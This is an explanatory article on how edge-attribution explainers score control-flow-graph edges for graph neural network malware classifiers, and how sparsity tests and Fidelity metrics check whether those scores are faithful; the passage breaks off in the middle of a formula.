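# Faithfulness of edge attributions in graph neural network malware classifiers, and the sparsity tests that check it

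## What does a graph neural network malware classifier read, and what would a faithful explanation of it be?

Malware is software that damages a computer, steals from it or gives an attacker control of it. A malware classifier labels a file, usually as "malicious" or "benign". Older detectors check files for signatures, which are patterns from known malware, and malware authors can often evade these detectors by making small changes to their code. Newer classifiers learn from examples. Some learn from control flow graphs (CFGs), which map the pieces of code in a program and the ways control can pass between them. These classifiers often use a graph neural network (GNN), a neural network that takes a graph as its input.

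A GNN classifier outputs a label but no explanation. Researchers therefore run a separate method, called an explainer, on the trained network to give each edge of the graph a score, or edge attribution, for how much it mattered to the label. These scores can be wrong even when the label is correct, and the errors are hard to detect because nobody knows beforehand which edges a trained network depends on. What an edge score can mean depends on the network's input.

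### From a Windows file to a graph

Windows programs come as Portable Executable (PE) files, which hold machine code, data and the headers Windows needs to load them. *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks* (Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2026) studies this format because Windows dominates consumer computing, so attackers who want to harm ordinary users have good reason to target it.

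To turn the machine code into a graph, an analysis tool cuts it into basic blocks. A basic block is a run of instructions that the processor enters only at the start and leaves only at the end. Each block becomes a node, and a directed edge runs from one block to another wherever control can pass between them. Ransomware, for instance, needs a loop that encrypts the victim's files. A much simplified graph would have one block that checks whether any files remain, one that encrypts a file and one that displays the ransom note. Edges run from the check to the encryption, from the encryption back to the check, and from the check to the note.

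Several of the malware studies extract their graphs with angr, an open-source Python toolkit for analysing compiled programs. Angr's manual page *Control-flow Graph Recovery (CFG)* describes two methods for building these graphs. CFGFast analyses the code without running it. It starts at the program's entry point, follows every jump, call or return whose destination it can work out, and adds an edge for each. It has trouble with indirect jumps, whose destinations the program computes as it runs.

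CFGEmulated, the slower method, uses symbolic execution, in which angr emulates the program but leaves unknown inputs as symbols instead of giving them values. When it reaches a branch such as "if the date is after 1 March", it follows both sides and records the condition each requires. At an indirect jump, a constraint solver (a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions) works out which destinations those conditions allow.

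Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection*, extract CFGs by symbolic execution and call them dynamic. They prefer these CFGs because static ones often miss paths introduced by obfuscation, indirect jumps or run-time code loading. A common example is packing, which keeps a program's real code compressed or encrypted until the program runs. Mitra, Torri and Mittal (2023), in *Survey of Malware Analysis through Control Flow Graph using Machine Learning*, note that a packed program's CFG at run time therefore differs from the one in the file.

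angr's developers describe CFGEmulated as more accurate in theory but typically less complete, because the emulator handles system calls and some hardware features imperfectly. "Dynamic" here refers to this emulation, not to a recording of the malware running on a live machine. Emulation can find edges that static analysis misses, but it can also fail to reach code that static analysis would have found. *A Research and Development Portfolio of GNN Centric Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dynamic graphs tend to be smaller than static ones and generally form a single connected piece. An edge that the extraction missed cannot receive a score, however much it matters to what the program does.

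The same block can appear in the graph several times. If two functions call a third, the third returns to a different place for each caller, and CFGEmulated by default analyses it separately for each. The graph then contains several nodes with identical instructions, and an explainer may score the edges around one copy high and those around another low.

The graphs are large. In their 2026 mixture-of-experts study, Shokouhinejad and colleagues used 319 benign programs from DikeDataset, whose graphs average about 9,100 nodes and 15,200 edges. The graphs of their 390 malware samples from the PMML collection average 14,200 nodes and 24,000 edges, and those of the 122 samples from BODMAS average 63,200 nodes and 66,000 edges. An explanation that keeps only 5% of the edges would still leave an analyst with roughly 760 edges for an average benign program and 3,300 for an average BODMAS sample.

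### From instructions to numbers

A GNN needs a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for every node. In *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025) first use rules to produce it, splitting each x86-64 instruction into seven fields. x86-64 is the instruction set of most desktop processors.

| Field | What it holds | Length |
|---|---|---|
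| Prefix | A segment register and three on-off modifiers | 9 or 10 |
| Opcode | The operation, such as an addition or a jump | 256 |
| ModRM | The addressing mode and the registers involved | 20 |
| SIB | The scale, index and base of a memory address | 20 |
| Displacement | An offset within a memory address | 64 |
| Immediate | A constant inside the instruction | 64 |
| Option | Which of the optional fields are present | 5 |

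The opcode field is a one-hot vector with 256 positions, one for each possible value, and only the actual opcode's position is 1. Displacements and constants are written as plain binary digits. The total length is 438 in the 2025 consistency paper and 439 in the 2026 one. They differ because the earlier paper counts nine positions in the prefix, although seven possible register values and three modifiers make ten. The group's overview also gives 439 for the earlier work, so that is probably the real length.

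The fields do not include the name of the Windows function that a call instruction reaches, or any text from the file. When a program calls a function that writes into another program's memory, an analyst learns a great deal from the function's name, but the network receives an opcode and the digits of an address.

A block usually contains several instructions, so the next operation merges their vectors into one. Shokouhinejad and colleagues allow for an average, a maximum or a learned weighting, while Higgins and colleagues add the vectors. If two of a block's four instructions share an opcode, for example, averaging puts 0.5 in the position for that opcode. Averages, maxima and sums all ignore the order of the instructions, so a block that decrypts a byte and then stores it gets the same vector as a block with the same instructions in reverse order.

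Finally, an autoencoder shortens the vector to 64 numbers. It consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses the input and a decoder that tries to rebuild the input from the compressed version. In the 2026 study, the encoder narrows the vector from 439 numbers to 256, then 128, then 64, and the decoder reverses those steps. Training minimises the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt instruction vectors. This objective includes no malware labels, so the 64 numbers retain what helps to rebuild an instruction, which may not be what separates malicious code from harmless code. Shokouhinejad and colleagues nonetheless write that the 64 numbers retain the information most relevant for malware detection.

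### From the graph to a label

So far each block's vector depends on that block alone. The GNN now lets neighbouring blocks influence one another through message passing. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard and fairly simple kind of GNN, one round of message passing follows a formula with two steps, a weighted sum and then a transformation of it:

$$m_i = \sum_{j \in S_i} \frac{h_j^{(l-1)}}{\sqrt{d_i\, d_j}}, \qquad h_i^{(l)} = \sigma\big(W^{(l)} m_i\big)$$

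Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of block $i$ after layer $l$, and $h_i^{(0)}$ is the 64-number vector from the autoencoder. The sum $m_i$ runs over $S_i$, the set containing block $i$ and its neighbours. $W^{(l)}$ is a table of weights that the network learns in training and applies to every block. The function $\sigma$ is simple and non-linear, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The degrees $d_i$ and $d_j$ are counts of neighbours. *A Survey on Malware Detection with Graph Representation Learning* (Bilot, El Madhoun and colleagues, 2023) gives the same rule in matrix form, which shows that each block counts as one of its own neighbours.

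The fraction makes each edge's weight depend on the other edges, as a small example shows. Suppose, for simplicity, that edges are two-way and that block A has neighbours B and C. A then has degree 3. B touches only A, so it has degree 2, and C has degree 12. In the new vector for A, A's own content gets the weight $1/\sqrt{3 \times 3} = 0.33$, B's gets $1/\sqrt{3 \times 2} = 0.41$ and C's gets $1/\sqrt{3 \times 12} = 0.17$. Deleting the edge between A and C removes C's contribution, but it also lowers A's degree to 2, which raises the weights of A and B to 0.5 each.

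The GCN in the consistency study has three such layers, so a block's final vector contains information only from blocks within three edges of it. In a graph with thousands of edges, most pairs of blocks are too far apart to affect each other's vectors. If a program decrypts its payload in one part of its code and contacts a remote server in a distant part, the network can combine the two facts only at the next stage, the readout.

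The readout pools all the block vectors into a single vector $h_G$ for the whole graph, for example by averaging or adding them. A last layer turns that into a prediction:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_c h_G + b_c)$$

$W_c$ and $b_c$ are learned weights, and the softmax function converts the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. The label is the class with the higher probability.

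### What an edge score can point to

All the network's information about what the code does comes from the block vectors. In this design, an edge determines only which blocks exchange vectors and, through the degrees, in what proportions. It has no content of its own, so the formula does not distinguish a conditional jump from a call or a return. GNNs can in principle take extra information on edges, but Higgins and colleagues only mention this option and do not pursue it. A block with no edges keeps its own term in the sum, so its content still reaches the readout if the block stays in the graph.

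A high score on the edge from B to A therefore means, at best, that passing B's vector to A mattered to the label. An analyst cannot use the score to identify which instruction in B was responsible, because B's instructions were combined into one vector before the GNN began. The responsible content may not even be in B. From the second layer on, B's vector includes what B received from its neighbours, so the content may have come from a block or two away.

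Higgins and colleagues blame the CFG, not GNNs or explainers, for the missing instruction. They propose using an assembly flow graph instead, in which every instruction is a node. They replace each block with a chain of its instructions, attaching incoming edges to the first instruction and outgoing edges to the last. Each edge then joins two instructions, so its score applies to that pair rather than to two whole blocks. Because these graphs can grow very large, the researchers first shrink the CFG by merging connected blocks and explain a classifier that works on the shrunken graph. They then expand only the region that the explanation highlights into single instructions.

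### What would make an explanation faithful

The explainers at issue are post-hoc, meaning they explain a trained model without changing it. Self-interpretable models instead have the explanation built into the network. Each post-hoc explainer considered here takes one file's graph and the trained classifier and returns a score for every edge. The highest-scored edges and the blocks they connect form the explanation subgraph, which an analyst would look at.

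According to Shokouhinejad and colleagues, analysts can use explanations to check alerts, decide what to investigate first and document findings with a rationale that others can examine. Explanations might also reveal that a classifier has learned the wrong thing. This is a reasonable concern with malware data because benign samples are hard to collect, so researchers commonly take them from the Windows installation itself. Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Malware Detection*, cite studies in which models told files apart solely by whether they belonged to the operating system. Such a model might score well on a test set from the same sources without having learned much about what makes a file malicious.

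An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model actually used. A classifier might label a file malicious because of start-up code that a certain compiler adds to every program. An explanation can expose this only if it is faithful, in which case it highlights that code.

Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a human expert. For that same file, an explanation that highlights a loop encrypting the user's documents is highly plausible, even though the classifier did not use the loop.

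In this example, the unfaithful explanation looks more convincing than the faithful one, which looks like a mistake. An expert can tell from the highlighted blocks whether an explanation is plausible, but not what the classifier depended on. Finding that out requires an experiment on the classifier, and the usual experiments are based on two further properties.

An explanation subgraph is necessary if removing it from the graph changes the model's prediction. For example, the encryption loop in a ransomware sample is necessary if removing it changes the label from "malicious" to "benign".

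An explanation is sufficient if the classifier makes the same prediction from it alone. For example, the encryption loop is sufficient if the classifier still outputs "malicious" when given only that loop.

Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. A program might both encrypt files and steal passwords. If a classifier reacts to either routine, each is sufficient for the label but neither is necessary, because the other remains when one is removed. If the classifier reacts only to the two together, each is necessary but neither is sufficient.

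Necessity and sufficiency both concern the model's own prediction, whether or not it is correct. When the classifier raises a false alarm over a harmless installer, some part of the installer's graph may be both necessary and sufficient for the alarm, and an explanation that finds this part is faithful. Anyone with the trained model can easily check both properties by removing parts of the graph and running the classifier again, and Fidelity scores quantify the results. The complete graph is always sufficient because it reproduces the prediction by definition, so sufficiency is informative only when the subgraph is a small part of the whole.

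## How do explainers compute a score for each edge?

A graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ possible subgraphs, because each edge can be in or out. The benign programs in the 2026 mixture-of-experts study average 15,200 edges, and for a graph of that size $2^M$ has more than 4,500 digits. That is too many to run the classifier on each one and find a small sufficient subgraph, meaning one that keeps the label. Most explainers therefore weaken edges gradually instead of only keeping or deleting them.

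### The edge mask

An edge mask is a list of multipliers, one per edge. The multiplier $m_{ij}$ scales the message that block $j$ passes to block $i$, so $j$'s term in the GCN's weighted sum becomes $m_{ij} h_j / \sqrt{d_i d_j}$. From here on, $m$ stands for a multiplier, not the weighted sum. In the original graph every multiplier is 1. A multiplier of 0.5 halves the message, and 0 stops it. The mask doesn't change the network's weights or the blocks' own vectors.

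Let $F(m)$ be the output to explain, such as the probability of "malicious", when the network runs with mask $m$. Since $F$ is a function of real numbers, an explainer can compute its slope with respect to any edge's mask value, or search for a mask that keeps $F$ high.

The earlier program that both encrypts files and steals passwords helps to compare the explainers. Suppose that edge 1 carries a message from the encryption code, edge 2 carries one from the password-stealing code, and the classifier reacts to either. No other edge matters, and the malware score, invented for illustration, is

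$$F(m_1, m_2) = \min(1,\; m_1 + m_2)$$

With both edges present, the sum is 2, and the cap limits the score to 1. Removing one edge lowers the sum to 1, so the score is still 1. The score falls to 0 only when both edges are removed.

### Saliency

Saliency measures how steeply the output changes when one multiplier moves slightly away from 1:

$$s_e = \left| \frac{\partial F}{\partial m_e} \right| \quad \text{at } m = (1, 1, \dots, 1)$$

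Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used this measure on image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, scoring pixels instead of edges. Their reasoning starts from linear models, where the size of an input's coefficient shows how much that input matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one input, and the slopes are that function's coefficients. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output back through the layers, computes all the slopes in a single pass, however many edges the graph has.

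Saliency takes the absolute value of the slope, which discards its sign. If strengthening one edge raises the malware score (slope 0.3) and strengthening another lowers it (slope −0.5), saliency ranks the second edge higher. The explanation subgraph for a "malicious" label can therefore contain edges that pushed the classifier towards "benign".

In the two-edge example, saliency gives both edges 0. The function has a kink only where $m_1 + m_2 = 1$, and the full mask is well away from it, so the slope at the full mask is exactly 0 in either direction for each multiplier. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show the same problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a single input $x$ and the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which equals $\min(1, x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is 0, so saliency gives $x$ no credit for the change.

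### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes how the slopes travel back through the network's ReLU units. Let $x$ be the input to such a unit and $g$ the gradient that reaches it from the layers above. Ordinary backpropagation passes $g$ on wherever $x$ was positive. The guided version also requires $g$ itself to be positive:

$$g_{\text{passed on}} = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } x > 0 \text{ and } g > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

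Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced the rule in *Striving for Simplicity* to show what the units of an image network respond to. Blocking negative gradients removes the signals from units that lower the activation of interest, which made the images sharper. The researchers note that the result is an imputed gradient, not a true one. This difference matters more for malware than it did for their images.

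The two-edge score shows why. Two small networks can compute it:

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - m_1 - m_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(m_1 + m_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(m_1 + m_2 - 1)$$

The two networks give the same output for every mask. At the full mask, the only ReLU in the left-hand network has a negative input, so no gradient passes back through it and both edges get a score of 0. In the right-hand network, both units are active, with incoming gradients of $+1$ and $-1$. Ordinary backpropagation sums these, so each edge gets 0, but guided backpropagation blocks the $-1$, so each edge gets 1.

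So the scores depend on how the network computes its answer as well as on the answer itself. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give the same scores for networks that compute the same function, a property they call implementation invariance. The score of 1 is arguably more useful here because it flags both edges, but an analyst cannot tell which kind of network they have.

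### Integrated Gradients

The trouble with a slope at the full mask is that it misses whatever happened on the way there. Sundararajan and colleagues deal with this by choosing a baseline input that stands for the absence of any evidence, moving in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and averaging the slopes along the way. With an all-zero edge mask as the baseline, the score for edge $e$ is

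$$\mathrm{IG}_e = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial m_e}(\alpha, \alpha, \dots, \alpha)\; d\alpha$$

All the multipliers rise together from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is their shared value. In practice, a computer averages the slopes at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calls are enough.

In the two-edge example, each slope is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards. Each edge therefore gets 0.5, and the two scores add up to 1, which is the difference between the output at the full mask and at the empty one. This holds for any network of this kind, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness:

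$$\sum_e \mathrm{IG}_e = F(1, \dots, 1) - F(0, \dots, 0)$$

According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), completeness means that the scores together account for the full change in output, so a reader can treat each score as one input's share of that change.

The scores add up to the difference between the network's output on the intact graph and its output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the output is close to 0, such as a black image, so that the scores divide up the entire output. An all-zero edge mask does not guarantee an output near 0. It stops every message, but each block keeps its own term in the sum, so the network still classifies the blocks as an unconnected collection. If it gives that collection a malware probability of 0.90 and the intact graph 0.98, the edge scores add up to only 0.08. Most of the malware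 probability then comes from the contents of the blocks, which a ranking of the edges does not show.

In their consistency study, Shokouhinejad and colleagues used CaptumExplainer, a tool that applies attribution methods to graphs, to run Integrated Gradients, saliency and guided backpropagation on malware CFGs. They mention a baseline when describing the method but don't specify it. An all-zero mask is the natural choice for edges, but a different baseline would change the total that the scores divide up.

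The straight line is also a choice, and another path can divide the score differently. If edge 1 rises to full strength before edge 2 starts, edge 1 gets the whole score of 1 and edge 2 gets nothing, and completeness still holds. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), all such paths satisfy the same requirements as the straight one except possibly symmetry, which requires interchangeable inputs to receive equal scores. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry and claim that no other single path satisfies it.

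Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients, and they derive the method from other sets of requirements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) acknowledges that these results strengthen the case for Integrated Gradients, but criticizes each of them for fixing the path and the class of methods in advance. For an edge mask, the method's straight-line path weakens every jump and call in the program by the same fraction. This is simple and treats all edges equally, but a jump at 30% strength doesn't correspond to anything in a program.

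### GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, doubted that gradients would work on graphs. An edge in the input is either present or absent, and the output may change sharply over a narrow range of multiplier values and stay flat elsewhere, so the slope at one point can be misleading. They instead search for a mask separately for each graph. On malware graphs, the gradient methods later scored better than GNNExplainer.

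GNNExplainer gives each edge an adjustable number $M_e$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and the result is the multiplier $m_e = \sigma(M_e)$. Gradient descent then adjusts all these numbers in small steps to minimise a loss, which for one graph is essentially

$$L(M) = -\log P(\hat{y} \mid m) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_e m_e \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_e H(m_e)$$

Here $P(\hat{y} \mid m)$ is the probability that the masked network gives to the label $\hat{y}$ it originally predicted. The first term is small when the masked graph keeps that label. The second penalises large masks, since a mask of all ones would otherwise be an acceptable solution. In the third, $H(m_e) = -m_e \log m_e - (1 - m_e)\log(1 - m_e)$ is the entropy of the multiplier, which is largest at 0.5 and zero at the extremes, so this term pushes multipliers towards 0 or 1. The weights $\lambda_1$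 and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the penalties. The network does not change. Finally, GNNExplainer discards the edges with low multipliers and presents the rest.

Ying and colleagues derive the first term from the goal of finding the subgraph that has the highest mutual information with the prediction, meaning the one that leaves the least uncertainty about the label. In practice the term rewards sufficiency, because it measures whether the model still predicts the same label from what the mask keeps. The loss doesn't measure what would happen if the highlighted edges were removed.

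In the two-edge example, if the penalties are modest, the way to keep the classifier's score at 1 with the lowest penalty is to keep one edge at full strength and switch the other off. GNNExplainer therefore tends to give one edge a score near 1 and the other a score near 0. Which edge gets the high score depends on the random numbers that the search starts from, so an analyst who runs it twice on the same file can get one explanation that the classifier reacted to encryption and another that it reacted to password theft.

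### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer has to start again for every file, and for an average BODMAS sample that means adjusting 66,000 numbers. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead train one small network, PGExplainer, to predict the mask for any graph. It works in these steps:

1. The trained classifier processes the graph and produces a final vector $z_i$ for every block.
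2. For each edge, the small network takes the vectors of the two blocks that the edge joins and outputs a number, $\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}([z_i; z_j])$. A high number means the edge should probably stay.
3. During training, PGExplainer turns these numbers into a random mask. For each edge it draws a random number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 and sets

$$m_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \varepsilon - \log(1 - \varepsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

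4. It runs the classifier with that mask, compares the prediction with the original one, and adjusts the small network so that they agree more closely. The loss adds up these disagreements over several random masks per graph and over all the training graphs, with penalties for size and entropy like GNNExplainer's.
5. For a new graph, PGExplainer computes $\omega_{ij}$ once for every edge and ranks the edges by it.

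The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the random multipliers come to 0 or 1. For an edge with $\omega = 2$ and a draw of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the multiplier is 0.45 at a temperature of 1 and 0.12 at a temperature of 0.1. As the temperature approaches 0, every multiplier approaches 0 or 1, and an edge with $\omega = 2$ gets a multiplier near 1 in about 88% of draws.

The work PGExplainer does to explain a new graph grows with the number of edges, while GNNExplainer repeats about that much work at every step of its search. Luo and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 108 times over GNNExplainer.

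The drawback is that PGExplainer scores an edge using only the vectors of its two blocks. In a three-layer network, these vectors contain no information from more than three edges away, so the score cannot reflect whether a redundant signal exists in a distant part of the program. If the two edges in the example join blocks with similar vectors, they must get similar scores. PGExplainer also decides independently whether to include each edge in a mask. If each edge were included half the time, a quarter of the masks would contain neither edge and the classifier would no longer predict the label, so training raises both scores. PGExplainer then reports both edges, while GNNExplainer reports only one.

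Both research groups tested their explainers mainly on graphs with a known pattern attached, such as a five-node "house", and measured how well the scores picked out the pattern's edges. They also used 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The molecules average about 30 atoms, which makes their graphs far smaller than a malware CFG. The groups disagree about what a correct explanation is for these molecules. Ying and colleagues count it as a success that GNNExplainer highlights a carbon ring along with two chemical groups known to be mutagenic. Luo and colleagues count the ring as a mistake, because harmless molecules have carbon rings too. Both arguments are about chemistry, so they concern plausibility and do not establish which atoms the trained network relied on.

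### What the different answers get right

The five explainers score the same two edges differently, although none of the calculations is wrong. A second invented classifier score, $F(m_1, m_2) = m_1 m_2$, makes the differences clearer. It depends on both signals being present, so removing either edge brings it to 0.

| | Either edge is enough: $\min(1, m_1 + m_2)$ | Both edges are needed: $m_1 m_2$ |
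|---|---|---|
| Score after removing one edge | 1 | 0 |
| Score after removing both | 0 | 0 |
| Saliency | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| GNNExplainer, with modest penalties | Near 1 and near 0, in either order | Near 1 and near 1 |

The zero saliency scores correctly show that small changes to either edge don't affect the output, and here removing either edge alone has no effect either. But the scores would mislead an analyst who took them to mean that the classifier ignored both edges. Deleting one edge at a time has the same weakness, because it can't detect a pair of edges when each makes up for the loss of the other.

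Integrated Gradients gives both edges a score of 0.5, and equal scores are correct because the edges play equal parts. But removing either edge would leave the output unchanged in the left-hand column and reduce it to zero in the right-hand column, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that removing the edge would halve the output. Since the method gives the same scores for both classifiers, an analyst cannot tell from the scores whether an edge is necessary.

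GNNExplainer's answer is a correct minimal explanation in the sense of sufficiency, because the one edge it keeps is enough to reproduce the label. But the near-zero score for the other edge is misleading. A reader would naturally conclude that the classifier had not reacted to the password-stealing code, when that code alone would have produced the same label.

### Soft masks and hard removal

GNNExplainer optimises a soft mask, in which an edge can have a strength such as 0.1 or 0.6. The tests that check these scores keep or remove whole edges, so a mask that works well in soft form can fail them.

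A further invented score shows how badly the ranking can go wrong:

$$F(m_1, m_2) = \min(1,\; 10\,m_1) \times (0.5 + 0.5\,m_2)$$

GNNExplainer can rank two edges in the wrong order. For example, the score might be 0 without edge 1, even though a tenth of that edge's normal strength is enough for its full effect. Removing edge 2 only halves the score, but edge 2 has its full effect only at full strength. With a small size penalty, GNNExplainer lowers edge 1 to 0.1, because a higher weight would add to the penalty without raising the score, and leaves edge 2 near 1. A test that keeps only the top-ranked edge then keeps edge 2, and the score falls from 1 to 0. Keeping edge 1 would have given a score of 0.5. The entropy penalty is meant to prevent such in-between weights, but when it is weak the search can still settle at 0.1. Integrated Gradients ranks the two edges correctly, but only narrowly,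 giving 0.525 to edge 1 and 0.475 to edge 2.

Ying and colleagues argue for the soft version by treating each multiplier as the probability that the edge exists, so that the soft graph is the average of many randomly drawn hard graphs. They then use Jensen's inequality to replace the average loss over the hard graphs with the loss on the soft graph. They acknowledge that this step assumes convexity, which neural networks do not satisfy, and they rely on good experimental results. Even if the loss were convex, Jensen's inequality would make the soft loss a lower bound on the average hard loss, not the upper bound that their paper states, so a low soft loss would not guarantee a low hard one. In the original two-edge example, a mask of 0.5 and 0.5 gives a perfect score of 1, but a quarter of the hard graphs drawn from it contain neither edge, so the average score over all the hard graphs is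 0.75.

PGExplainer narrows the gap between training and testing because, at a low temperature, it trains on masks whose values are nearly all close to 0 or 1. Some gap remains because training uses random selections of edges, whereas a test uses the top-ranked edges.

Multiplying an edge's message by exactly 0 can also have a different effect from deleting the edge. In the earlier GCN example with blocks A, B and C, deleting the edge between A and C raised the weights of A and B from 0.33 and 0.41 to 0.5 each, because A had one fewer neighbour. If the software applies the mask after it has computed the degrees, C's message disappears but the other two weights stay at 0.33 and 0.41. How a test treats blocks matters even more. Masking an edge leaves both of its blocks in the graph, where they still reach the readout. A test that keeps only the top-ranked edges and the blocks they connect removes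 every other block and the instructions in it. The drop in the score may then come from the missing instructions, which edge masks don't change.

### CFGExplainer ranks blocks instead

In 2022, Herath, Wakodikar and colleagues presented *CFGExplainer*, which they believed was the first explainer for GNN malware classifiers. They score blocks rather than edges because blocks contain the code an analyst has to read. Their classifier sorts files into eleven malware families and a benign class.

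CFGExplainer has two parts, a scoring network and a second classifier called the surrogate. For each training graph, the original GNN first produces a final vector $z_j$ for every block, as well as a predicted label $\hat{y}$. The scoring network turns each $z_j$ into a score $\psi_j$ between 0 and 1. CFGExplainer multiplies each block's vector by its score and passes the weighted vectors to the surrogate, which tries to predict $\hat{y}$ from them:

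$$L = -\log P_{\text{surrogate}}\big(\hat{y} \mid \psi_1 z_1, \dots, \psi_N z_N\big)$$

Training adjusts the scoring network and the surrogate together to reduce this loss. The surrogate should perform better when its input gives useful blocks more weight, so the scoring network should learn to give those blocks high scores.

To explain a file, CFGExplainer scores all its blocks and removes the lowest-scoring ones (for example, 10% of the total), along with all their edges. It then runs the GNN on the smaller graph, rescores the remaining blocks and removes the next batch, repeating this until only the last 10% are left. It ranks the blocks in reverse order of removal. Edges have no scores of their own, and each one stays in the graph until either of its blocks is removed.

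It is doubtful that these scores reflect the original model. The surrogate is trained on the original GNN's vectors and predictions, including its mistakes, but the loss doesn't require it to use the same features as the GNN to predict the label. Suppose every ransomware sample in the training data contains both an encryption loop and start-up code from a particular compiler, the vectors carry traces of both, and the original classifier relies on the start-up code. The surrogate starts from random weights, so it could learn to rely on the loop instead and predict the labels equally well. The scoring network would then rank the loop highest, and the explanation would look excellent to an analyst even though it was wrong about the classifier.

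The loss also has no size penalty, so training pushes an unimportant block's score down only if the block interferes with the surrogate's predictions. The absolute level of the scores means little, because the predictions would be the same if the scoring network halved every score and the surrogate doubled the weights in its first layer.

Herath and colleagues say they trained a new classifier because reusing the GNN's own final classifier would have changed its weights, and with them the block vectors. That reason is not convincing, since they could have frozen the weights, as PGExplainer does when it trains only its own small network and keeps the entire GNN fixed. A frozen classifier would have tied the scores to how the original model uses the vectors. Instead, the link to the original model comes mostly from the evaluation, in which Herath and colleagues ran the top-ranked blocks through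 the original GNN to check whether it still identified the malware family.

### How long an explanation took

Herath and colleagues also timed CFGExplainer against three other explainers on the same data, whose largest graph has 7,352 blocks and 13,576 edges. One of them, SubgraphX, searches through subgraphs by removing blocks step by step. It rates each subgraph by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a player's contribution over the different groups it could join.

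| Explainer | Training beforehand | Average time per graph |
|---|---|---|
| CFGExplainer | 2 h 11 min | 3.9 min |
| PGExplainer | 2 h 46 min | 6.4 min |
| GNNExplainer | None | 42.8 min |
| SubgraphX | None | 127.8 min |

These figures are from 2022, on a Tesla P100 graphics card, so they are a poor guide to how long the same methods would take on current hardware, but the ranking by speed is still useful. CFGExplainer and PGExplainer do most of their computation in advance, during training. Compared with GNNExplainer, they save enough time per file to make up for their training after four files for CFGExplainer and five for PGExplainer. SubgraphX took over two hours per file, which was too slow for an analyst with a queue of alerts.

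PGExplainer was about 7 times faster than GNNExplainer here, whereas Luo and colleagues measured speedups of up to 108 times on much smaller graphs. Herath and colleagues point out that PGExplainer's input could grow with the square of the number of blocks, because it works on pairs of blocks. But PGExplainer needs to score only the edges that exist, so this would happen only if nearly every block had an edge to every other. The largest graph in Herath and colleagues' data has fewer than two edges per block.

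The comparison leaves out the gradient methods. Saliency and guided backpropagation each take one forward pass and one backward pass, and Integrated Gradients repeats both for each point on its path. The compute per file is therefore easy to predict, and these methods need no training.

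## How does a sparsity perturbation test work?

Different explainers can rank the edges of the same file's graph differently, and the rankings alone do not show which edges the classifier depended on. In a sparsity perturbation test, researchers check a ranking by keeping only the top-ranked edges, or by removing them, and seeing whether the classifier still predicts the same label.

### The procedure

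In their consistency study, Shokouhinejad and colleagues applied the test to malware CFGs. It has six steps:

1. Run the explainer on a file's graph and rank the edges from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Choose a share of edges to keep, between 5% and 95%.
3. Build two graphs. The explanation subgraph contains the top-ranked edges and the blocks they connect, and the complement contains the remaining edges.
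4. Run the classifier on both graphs without retraining or changing it.
5. Compare the two new predictions with the original one, and average the results over all the test files.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for other shares and plot the averages as a curve.

A benign program of average size has 15,200 edges, so a 5% share puts 760 in the explanation subgraph and 14,440 in the complement. If the explanation is good, the classifier should reproduce its original label from the 760 edges alone and give a different label from the complement. At 95%, the explanation subgraph has 14,440 edges, so reproducing the label is little evidence that the explanation is good.

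The test takes little compute. The explainer runs only once per file, and if the shares rise in steps of five percentage points, the classifier runs 38 more times, twice for each of 19 shares.

By 2020, security researchers were using a simpler version, which Warnecke and colleagues called descriptive accuracy in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. They removed the $k$ features that an explainer ranked highest, then recorded the classifier's score for its original label. A steeper drop in that score indicated a better explanation. They did not run the opposite test, which keeps only the top-ranked features. For graphs, *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024) credits the removal test to a 2019 paper by Pope and colleagues.

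### Fidelity+ and Fidelity-

Fidelity+ measures necessity by removing the explanation subgraph. Fidelity- measures sufficiency by keeping nothing else. In the label version, each is the share of files whose predicted label changes:

$$\mathrm{Fidelity}^{+} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(G_i \setminus S_i) = \hat{y}(G_i)\big]$$

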